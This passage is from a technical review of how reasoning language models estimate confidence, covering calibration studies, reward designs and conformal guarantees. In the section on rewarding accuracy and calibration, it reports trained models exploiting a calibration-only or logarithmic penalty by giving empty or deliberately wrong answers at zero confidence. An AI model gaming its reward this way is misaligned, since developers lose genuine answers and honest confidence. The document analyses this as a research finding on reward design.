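The wording of the request also affected the results. The main experiments asked the model to reflect on how certain it was, but a plain request for a confidence did better in mathematics (0.732 against 0.694), so the combined score may have been compared with a slightly weak baseline there. The worst of the six versions added a second pass that looked for hedging language in the reasoning chain. This fits Althoubi's finding that hedging words lost their predictive value after a correction for length.

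#### Reading a single chain

Other methods try to get more information out of one response. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compares more than ten estimators that work from representations of the reasoning chain. It uses 347,496 chains collected from six reasoning models on medical, financial, legal, mathematical and general questions, with every answer labelled right or wrong.

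The best AUROC was 0.672, from estimators that use the chain's text, so a wrong answer still outranked a right one in about a third of right-wrong pairs. The best ECE was 0.148, from estimators that use the chain's structure. No estimator was best on both measures, and more complex estimators didn't reliably beat simple ones.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between discrimination and calibration. The trade-off isn't necessarily fundamental, because adjusting the scores can lower the ECE without changing their order, but the low AUROC is harder to fix.

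Uncertainty trace profiles, which summarise how uncertainty rises and falls along a chain, did better on easier problems. Grünefeld and colleagues report AUROCs of up to 0.807, but the highest came from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which isn't a reasoning model. The table gives their results for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and for self-certainty, an existing score based on token probabilities. ProntoQA is a set of short logic problems.

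| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (1.5B), reasoning model | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B), reasoning model | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

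The profile's advantage over self-certainty ranged from 0 to 0.08 for the two reasoning models. Results on ProntoQA were also much less consistent, and were close to chance for two of the five models.

The best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. This suggests that a program could stop some bad chains early. However, an ordinary model's entire GSM8K solution may be only a few hundred tokens long, so the result would be more impressive for a chain of 10,000 tokens. Length may also partly explain why the profile predicts correctness, since a slope measured per token tends to be flatter in a longer chain.

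An uncertainty profile that predicts correct answers in one model may not do so in another. In Llama 3.1, uncertainty followed a straight line more closely when the answer was right, but in the reasoning models it did so when the answer was wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and question set, so their results don't show whether a classifier would work on a different model or question set.

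One measure used by Grünefeld and colleagues estimates how much the probability of the final answer would change if the model's parameters were slightly different. Unexpectedly, it tended to be lower for wrong answers. They suggest that the wrong answers were closer to the model's training data. A model may therefore be uncertain about its steps while favoring a wrong answer that resembles that data.

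### Does more reasoning improve stated confidence?

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons, and the ordinary model had a higher AUROC in the other three. The tables list identical results for the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3 on all six question sets. This looks like a copying error, so up to six of the 36 comparisons may be wrong.

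Better accuracy can't explain all of the improvement. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% against 64%), but it still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues edited the chains of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to find out which parts helped, then asked it again for an answer and a confidence estimate. TriviaQA is another set of factual questions.

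| Chain | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives left only the steps that supported the final answer, and the model became about as badly calibrated as it was with no chain. The AUROC fell less, so even a one-sided chain helped the model rank its answers.

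Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model overconfident, but better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones by confidence. On TriviaQA, it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the 65% answers were mostly wrong. Hedging phrases seem to help lower the average confidence to a sensible level, but they don't help identify wrong answers.

#### A few hundred tokens can be enough

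In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) directly varied the length of the reasoning chain. They gave 270 questions to DeepSeek-R1-32B, a distilled reasoning model. They cut the chain off when the model used up its reasoning budget, and added "Wait" to make it continue when it stopped early.

Without a chain of thought, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC reached 0.80, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. On factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.66 without a chain of thought to 0.84 with about 220 tokens, although accuracy hardly changed (51% and 53%).

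Another uncertainty estimate came from giving the chains to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and measuring the spread of its predictions of the final answer. With chains of about 3,400 tokens, this estimate had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.57, so they were related but far from identical.

In Podolak and Verma's experiment, the model couldn't state a useful confidence without reasoning first, but its probabilities over answers were already informative. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers given without any reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.88 on the same questions. This counts against their conclusion that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty, and that useful confidence appears only after it has explored possible answers in writing.

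Yoon and colleagues also tried adding "Wait" to make models reason longer, but this didn't reliably improve calibration. This result is compatible with Podolak and Verma's because they found a large gain when the model went from no reasoning to a few hundred tokens, whereas Yoon and colleagues extended chains that the models had already finished.

#### When reasoning makes wrong answers more confident

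Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are often more pessimistic in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, stating that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". They compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and averaged the two models' results.

Taking all the question sets together, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered the ECE by 5.5. But on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose by much more.

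On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, high effort raised the ECE by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, the ECE equals the model's average confidence, so both models became more confident in answers that were still wrong. This doesn't show that the ranking got worse, because confidence in right answers may have risen by more.

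Confidence in wrong answers can rise even as the estimates improve overall. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. With more reasoning, it gets 60 right, and gives those a confidence of 90% and the 40 wrong ones 80%. Its confidence in wrong answers has risen by 10 points, but the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy has shrunk from 30 points to 26, and its AUROC has risen from 0.5 to 1.

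*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) reports that longer reasoning can cause overconfidence in a small model too, but the evidence is weak. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, 47 trick questions at four levels of reasoning. Only 42% of the responses were usable across the whole study, which included a larger model. The reported ECE rose from 0.044 with no reasoning to 0.104 with two or three sentences, then fell to 0.050 with a full solution and 0.015 with the most reasoning, so even by these figures the model was best calibrated when it reasoned most.

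The figures are also inconsistent with each other. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another:

Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b| ≥ |accuracy − mean confidence|

Hiremath and Hiremath report a difference of 0.493 with no reasoning and 0.245 with the most reasoning. Both are several times larger than the ECEs. If the differences are right, reasoning halved the model's overconfidence, so the study is poor evidence that longer reasoning causes overconfidence.

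#### The same two models on different questions

The clearest explanation for the mixed results comes from two studies that happened to compare the same pair of models. Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version with additional training on long reasoning chains. So did Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*. In each cell, the ordinary model comes first and the reasoning model second:

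| Questions | Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | Yoon and colleagues | 72%, 73% | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | Yoon and colleagues | 52%, 49% | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.720, 0.749 |
| FreshQA (facts, some recent) | Zeng and colleagues | 35%, 36% | 0.438, 0.483 | 0.732, 0.769 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | Zeng and colleagues | 5%, 7% | 0.623, 0.702 | 0.615, 0.611 |
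| AIME (competition mathematics) | Zeng and colleagues | 10%, 66% | 0.752, 0.240 | 0.695, 0.813 |

The reasoning model was better calibrated on factual questions when it could answer about half or more of them correctly, and worse calibrated when it could answer few. Considering alternatives may help a model identify doubtful answers if it has some relevant knowledge, but if it has almost none, reasoning may just produce arguments for a guess.

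On FreshQA, the reasoning model ranked its answers better than the ordinary model did, as measured by AUROC, even though its calibration was worse. It would therefore be the better choice for discarding the least reliable answers, but not for uses that take its percentages literally.

On AIME, most of the improvement in calibration came from better accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. By that calculation, average confidence was about 85% for the ordinary model and 90% for the reasoning model, which got far more answers right. The increase in AUROC is better evidence than the drop in ECE that the reasoning model's confidence had become more informative.

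Some of the differences between the two studies may come from their methods. The studies used different prompts, and Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for questions that a model attempted. On the two factual sets they used, the ordinary model declined to answer 2,492 questions, while the reasoning model declined 76. The reasoning model therefore answered many questions that the ordinary model avoided, and these were probably harder than average. Answering instead of saying "I don't know" is also a form of overconfidence, but an ECE that covers only attempted questions can't measure it directly.

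### Why the answer's probability becomes less informative

Reasoning usually improves stated confidence as an estimate of correctness, but it often makes the probability of the answer tokens a worse estimate. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) attributes the decline to the text before the answer, which has usually reached a conclusion already and so makes the answer easy to predict.

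In the peaches problem, a model that has written "17 − 11 = 6" will almost certainly answer 6. Its uncertainty was about whether to add or subtract, so the probability of writing that chain reflects it. Sampling several complete responses can reveal this uncertainty, because some may add instead.

Welch and colleagues tested models that take images as well as text. They scored the estimates with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much discarding the least confident answers reduces the error rate. A score of 1 means that the estimate ranks answers perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than discarding answers at random. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, without a chain and then with one:

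| Questions | Accuracy | Answer-token probability | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 64%, 70% | 0.432, 0.219 | 0.345, 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | 38%, 46% | 0.450, 0.123 | 0.107, 0.434 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge about images) | 56%, 52% | 0.525, 0.241 | 0.436, 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 79%, 76% | 0.710, 0.231 | 0.525, 0.264 |

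Reasoning made answer-token probability a worse estimate on all four sets, including the two where accuracy improved. Self-consistency got better on every set except breed identification, a recognition task where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy and made every estimate worse. When the model was asked whether its answer was correct, the probability of "yes" was a better estimate after reasoning on MathVista and MMMU-Pro but a worse one on the other two sets.

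The drop was generally larger in a version of the model trained to reason. On MathVista, that version's answer-token probability scored 0.011, about the same as discarding answers at random, while its self-consistency scored 0.767, the highest of any estimate.

#### Hiding the answer in the chain

If the chain inflates the answer's probability by stating the answer, hiding the answer should undo some of that inflation. Welch and colleagues tested this on 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the answer appeared in the chain. They replaced each appearance with a mask and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. As a control, they masked the same number of other tokens at random.

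| Condition | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No chain | 0.498 |
| Full chain | 0.141 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 |
| Answer masked | 0.475 |

Masking the answer restored almost all of the lost ranking quality, although the answers were the same as with the full chain. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least on this set. The evidence was less clear on MathVista, where masking random tokens caused a large drop, perhaps because it destroyed parts of the calculation.

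Across the question sets, answers that the chain mentioned more often also had higher probabilities, even when they were wrong. Chain length doesn't explain the inflation, since confidence tended to be lower for longer chains.

Del and colleagues found that self-consistency in gpt-oss-20b was a weaker signal with high reasoning effort than with low effort in mathematics, physics and psychology. This result and Welch and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves self-consistency could both be right, because the two studies made different comparisons. Del and colleagues compared the two settings at the same total number of tokens, so longer chains meant fewer responses, which makes self-consistency a cruder score. Welch and colleagues used ten responses both with and without a chain, and compared reasoning with no reasoning rather than a long chain with a short one.

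### How training changes the estimates

Developers can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model in several ways, which affect confidence differently. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the first stage was training on another model's chains, which produced R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The company Skywork then used reinforcement learning to turn this model into Skywork-OR1-32B.

On AIME, the reinforcement learning stage lowered the ECE from 0.240 to 0.183 and raised the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.928. Accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, so better accuracy can't explain these improvements. Average confidence, calculated as before, fell from about 90% to 70%. The ECE on SimpleQA also fell, from 0.702 to 0.624, which brought it back to the level of the ordinary model. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the same stage lowered the ECE on SimpleQA only from 0.719 to 0.705.

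These results are for stated confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied token probabilities, comparing three ways of training the base model Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them.

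The AUROC in the table shows how well DeepConf's token confidence at the first token, before any reasoning, predicted whether the model would solve the problem by majority vote. The last two columns compare the accuracy of a vote among all the responses with that of a vote among only the 10% with the highest average token confidence. All the figures are averages over four sets of competition problems.

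| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote of all responses | Vote of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence was useful after the reasoning chain but misleading before it. The AUROC of 0.320 before the chain means the model was usually more confident at the start of problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. Reversing the scores would give 0.680, slightly better than the best model in the table, but a developer would have to check the scores against labelled answers to know to reverse them.

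For the other two trained models, voting with only the most confident 10% of responses lowered accuracy. Their confidence may still have been informative, because a vote with so few responses would probably be less accurate even if they were chosen at random. A comparison with a random 10% would separate the effect of choosing by confidence from the effect of having fewer votes.

The part of the chain where confidence was most informative also differed between models. After reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had settled on an approach. After on-policy distillation, it was useful early in the chain, but later wrong responses could have higher confidence than right ones. Li, Du and colleagues therefore used only the parts of the chain where each model's confidence was reliable. This raised the reinforcement learning model's accuracy to 63.5% when they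 used the most confident 5% of responses. The method didn't help the other two models enough to beat an ordinary vote.

An average over the whole chain can therefore combine useful and misleading parts, and which parts are useful depends on the model's training. A token-probability score that works for one model needs retesting before use on another, even if both share the same base model.

### Calibration of leading models

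Mei and colleagues tested four leading reasoning models from early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini). On the harder question sets, the models often gave confidences above 85% for wrong answers. Claude was the best calibrated overall, and Gemini and o3-mini were the worst.

Both models tended to be better calibrated on the question sets they answered more accurately. Across the five sets, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude. A model that always stated a confidence of 95% would also have a correlation of −1 as long as its accuracy stayed below 95%, because its ECE would fall by as much as its accuracy rose. Gemini's low ECE on easy questions is therefore not good evidence that its confidence responded to difficulty.

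Mei and colleagues also tried having a fresh copy of the model review the chain for flaws before giving a new confidence. When asked what year Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra, the model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the right answer was 1969. The review flagged the chain's reliance on guesses about the artists' lives and lowered the confidence to 20%. Such reviews improved calibration for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, particularly on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident.

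Larger models may be better calibrated, since Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size. But newer models can look well calibrated on older question sets just because they get nearly every question right. For example, a model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer has an ECE of only 0.02 if it gets 97% of the questions right. A low ECE for a newer model is much stronger evidence of good calibration if the model still gets a fair share of the questions wrong.

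## Can an estimate be fitted to correct answers, and what is then guaranteed?

Developers can train a model to state better confidence by rewarding both correct answers and confidence that matches the outcome. This greatly improves calibration on questions like those used in training and improves it less reliably on others, but it guarantees nothing about new answers. Conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold, gives a mathematical guarantee that holds on average for new questions from the same distribution as the examples. The guarantee applies only to what the labels record.

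### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

The usual reward for a right answer doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a confident guess costs nothing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

R = c − (q − c)²

With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average reward is

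p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns p² on average. For p = 0.7, a confidence of 0.7 earns an average of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for a confidence of 0.5 and 0.40 for a confidence of 1. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the answer 28 has a 70% chance of being right and the answer 6 has a 20% chance, giving 28 with a confidence of 0.7 earns an average of 0.49, while giving 6 with a confidence of 0.2 earns 0.04.

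The reward needs both the correctness term and the calibration penalty. With only the penalty, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0 or 1. Reaching 0 is easier, because the model only has to give answers that are certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero.

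The form of the penalty also affects whether a model tries to answer correctly. With a logarithmic penalty, −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, the average penalty for any given answer is still lowest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right. But when p is below about 0.65, a model that reports p honestly gets a negative reward on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets exactly zero. In a toy task, a model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next. Trained with the logarithmic penalty, it chose an invalid option almost every time. With the squared penalty, it made real predictions and got 34.4% right. The problem doesn't always arise, since a model trained with the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA didn't collapse in this way and reached 59.5% accuracy.

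The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant passages removed. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
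| Correctness reward, separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness reward produced a model that was almost always 90% to 100% confident, so its answers couldn't be ranked by confidence. The combined reward fixed much of this but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. It also did better than the classifier, a second model of the same size.

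The advantage was smaller in other experiments. After training on mathematics, the combined reward gave an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.78 for the classifier. The combined reward reached 0.78 only when the model had first learned from 500 examples that included an analysis of uncertainty by DeepSeek-R1. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.36 for the correctness reward.

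### Separate targets before and after reasoning

The same squared penalty works when the target is a proportion instead of a single outcome. Finlay and colleagues use this in CALIBER, which trains a model's confidence both before and after reasoning. They train the first on the model's success rate over 32 attempts per question, and the second on whether the answer it has just given is right.

CALIBER adds the two calibration rewards to a reward for correctness and one for using the right format. Finlay and colleagues compared it with simplified versions of earlier methods on BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers:

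| Training | 7B model, ECE | AUROC | 30B model, ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Confidence before reasoning, success-rate target | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Confidence after answering, success-rate target | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| Confidence after answering, this answer's correctness | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
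| CALIBER, confidence after answering | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly improved the smaller model. For the larger model, its lead in ECE is too small to mean much, especially since Finlay and colleagues picked the best of several training checkpoints using the same 1,000 problems. The second row is a real example of nearly constant confidence that looks well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC close to chance.

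The choice between the success rate and individual outcomes as a training target matters more for the confidence given after answering than for the one given before reasoning. Before reasoning, both targets lead to the same best value, because the success rate is the mean of the individual outcomes, though training on individual outcomes is noisier. After answering, a right and a wrong answer to the same question share one success rate, so training on that rate does little to teach the model to tell them apart.

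Finlay and colleagues tested this by swapping the targets. CALIBER's original targets gave the lower ECE in seven of eight comparisons, including all six on question sets outside mathematics. On GPQA, the 30B model had an ECE of 0.025 with the original targets and 0.143 with the swapped ones. AUROC changed much less, and was higher with the swapped targets in two of the eight comparisons. This would make sense if AUROC on these sets mostly reflects which questions are hard. Comparing the second confidence on right and wrong answers to the same question would be a stricter test of whether it depends on the answer.

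The second confidence does respond to something. On one problem, the model had to find how many people each person infects if 196 have flu after two rounds. It set up the wrong equation, found no whole-number solution, and guessed 14 instead of 13. Its confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.30. The first confidence was much less successful in the 30B model, as its averages show:

| Questions (accuracy) | Before reasoning, right answers | Wrong answers | After answering, right answers | Wrong answers |
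|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (82%) | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.868 | 0.646 |
| TriviaQA (57%) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.797 | 0.525 |
| SimpleQA (5%) | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.534 | 0.443 |

Before reasoning, the model was about 88% confident on SimpleQA, where it answered 5% of questions correctly. Finlay and colleagues suggest that an early estimate of difficulty may explain why CALIBER carries over to new subjects, but the 30B model hardly made such an estimate. The 7B model did somewhat better, averaging 0.785 and 0.626 on BigMathDigits before reasoning.

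### Training on sampled entropy

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, train a model to state the uncertainty that repeated sampling would reveal. The method therefore needs repeated sampling only during training, rather than in everyday use.

They first sample several answers to each training question and turn them into embeddings. A matrix of similarities between the embeddings, scaled so that its eigenvalues λ sum to 1, gives the von Neumann entropy:

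H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

If ten answers form two groups, one of seven identical answers and one of three, with no similarity between the groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3. The entropy is then 0.61, the same as the ordinary entropy of the answers. Partial similarity between the groups would lower it.

The second stage fits a curve to labelled answers, because an entropy such as 0.61 isn't a probability of error. The method is Platt scaling, which computes 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)) from the entropy s and chooses A and B to match the observed errors. In the third stage, the model takes a question and its earlier answer, generates reasoning about its uncertainty, and outputs a number u. Its reward is 1 − max(0.05, |u − target|), where the target is the value from the fitted curve.

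The absolute gap works here because the target is already a probability. If the targets were right-or-wrong labels, minimising the average absolute gap would push the model's estimates towards 0 or 1.

The comparison method used the squared penalty on individual right-or-wrong labels. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on factual questions:

| Training target | Factual questions, ECE | AUROC | GSM8K, ECE | AUROC |
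|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| This answer's correctness | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Calibrated entropy | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The entropy target gave much better calibration, but slightly worse ranking on both sets. The very low ECE on GSM8K may only mean that the model's average uncertainty was close to its error rate, because an AUROC of 0.667 means that its uncertainty often failed to separate wrong answers from correct ones.

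The entropy target is the same for every answer to a question, so 28 and 6 would get the same value. Correctness labels affect it only through the two numbers A and B. If the model answers 6 every time, the entropy is zero and the reward favours low uncertainty, even though every answer is wrong. A correctness target would penalise that confidence directly. The entropy method therefore teaches the model to report how consistent its answers are, on a scale adjusted to match average accuracy.

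### A guarantee from labelled examples

None of these training methods limits how often a new answer will be wrong. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers and limits the chance that the right one is missing. This limit doesn't depend on the model or its confidence being accurate.

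Suppose we have nine problems with known answers and sample ten responses to each. As a score, we use 1 minus the share of responses that give the right answer. In increasing order, the nine scores are

0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1

We want a new problem's set to contain the right answer at least 80% of the time, so the permitted error rate α is 0.2. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.8. The set for a new problem therefore includes every answer with a share of at least 0.2. If seven responses to the peaches problem give 28, two give 6 and one gives 187, the set is {28, 6}.

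If the new problem comes from the same distribution as the nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. This guarantees at least an 80% chance that the score falls within the threshold, in which case the set contains the right answer. When there are no ties, the chance is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 90%.

The guarantee holds even with a bad score, but the sets may be too large to be useful. If the shares were random, the method would have to include many answers to reach 80% coverage. Having too few labelled problems also enlarges the sets. For 95% coverage, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the set would have to include every possible answer.

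The 80% is an average over possible sets of labelled problems as well as over new questions. With nine labelled problems and no ties, about one set in 20 would produce a threshold whose true coverage is below 57%. With 500, the true coverage would usually be within about four points of 80%.

The guaranteed 80% coverage is also an average over easy and hard questions. If three quarters of the questions are easy and always covered, coverage on the rest can be as low as 20% without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also does not mean that the particular set {28, 6} has an 80% chance of containing the right answer.

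#### Accepting one answer

A user who wants a single answer needs a different guarantee, a limit on the error rate among answers that pass a threshold. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) calculates how many labelled examples this takes. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in m of them is 0.9^m. This falls below 10% at m = 22, so 22 accepted examples with no errors are enough to certify, with 90% confidence, that one threshold keeps the error rate below 10%. Testing 20 thresholds gives 20 chances of a lucky result, so each test has to be stricter, and the minimum rises to 51 accepted examples with no errors. If 5% of the accepted examples are wrong, certifying the same limit across 20 thresholds takes about 195 of them.

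With fewer examples, the procedure usually abstains, accepting no answers. Balaji tested seven open models on GSM8K with 67 to 158 labelled problems each. For a target error rate of 5%, the procedure accepted less than 0.1% of answers on average with every confidence score.

Abstaining also makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds, because an abstention counts as a success. The guarantee caps the chance that the procedure issues a bad threshold at δ. If the procedure issues a threshold with probability P, the chance that an issued threshold is bad can be as high as δ/P, or 1 when P is smaller than δ. In one simulation, the procedure issued a threshold in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the target. The overall failure rate was still under 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%. The excesses were usually small, with medians of 4% to 12% of the target in most settings, so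 with a target of 11%, the actual value might be about 12%.

### Guarantees about reasoning and explanations

Conformal methods can use labels for reasoning as well as for answers. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026) does this with a method called CoRAP. It samples up to 16 responses to a question, drops those with a low average token probability, and stops when the best remaining response has a high enough probability and its answer is likely enough given its reasoning. It returns a set of complete responses.

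CoRAP fails on a question if no response in the set has both the right answer and reasoning that passes a check. To choose its thresholds, it counts failures on labelled examples for many combinations of thresholds. Suppose one combination fails on 20 of 100 examples and the permitted failure rate is 30%. A true rate of 30% would produce 20 or fewer failures less than 2% of the time, so this result is good evidence that the true rate is lower. CoRAP corrects for the number of combinations tested and abstains if no combination passes.

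The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − ε over the labelled examples, the failure rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most α. The default ε is 0.2. Setting α = 0.4 permits failure on up to 40% of questions. At that setting, one model's sets on CLEVR-Math, a collection of arithmetic questions about images, contained 2.76 responses on average. The guarantee doesn't identify which response in a set is good, and the others may be wrong.

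The check on reasoning is much weaker than the name "valid reasoning" suggests. A chain passes if its ROUGE-L score against a reference explanation is above 0.2. If the reference is "Steven has 11 more than Jake. 17 + 11 = 28. Steven has 28.", the chain "Steven has 17 − 11 = 6. So Steven has 28." has an F1 of about 0.67 and would easily pass, even though it subtracts where it should add. The experiments therefore bound how often they fail to include a right answer whose reasoning shares enough words with the reference. Li, Zhao and Huai note that a better check could replace this one and the mathematics would still hold.

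*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Li and Huai, 2025) presents an earlier method, by two of the same researchers, for a different kind of explanation. A model rates the importance of each word in a medical question, and the words rated above a threshold form the explanation. Human annotators mark the words they consider essential, and the loss is the share of these that the explanation misses. If the annotators marked "17", "11" and "fewer" in the peaches problem, an explanation with only "17" and "fewer" would have a loss of 1/3.

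The theorem guarantees that the average loss on new questions is at most α. Li and Huai tested α = 0.45 and α = 0.8, so even the stricter setting lets explanations miss 45% of the words that annotators marked, on average. In their conclusion, Li and Huai describe the guarantee as a limit on the share of words that annotators didn't mark, but the theorem sets no such limit, since an explanation that includes every word in the question has a loss of zero.

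This guarantee doesn't cover the correctness of the answer or the steps that led to it. It also doesn't cover faithfulness, because the labels come from human readers.

Conformal factuality comes closer to checking the content of a chain. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes the method as splitting a response into separate claims, giving each a risk score, and keeping only those that score below a calibrated threshold. With a good risk score, it could remove "Jake has 18" from a chain that still reaches the right answer.

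### When the questions change

All these guarantees depend on new questions resembling the labelled ones. Balaji applied thresholds set on one benchmark to others. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new benchmark was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. This error rate correlated strongly with the model's overall error rate on the new benchmark (rank correlation 0.88).

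Li and Huai's method has a variant for reworded questions, which gives each word the highest importance it receives in any version of the question with up to a fixed number of words replaced by synonyms. This protects against those substitutions, but not against a change of subject.

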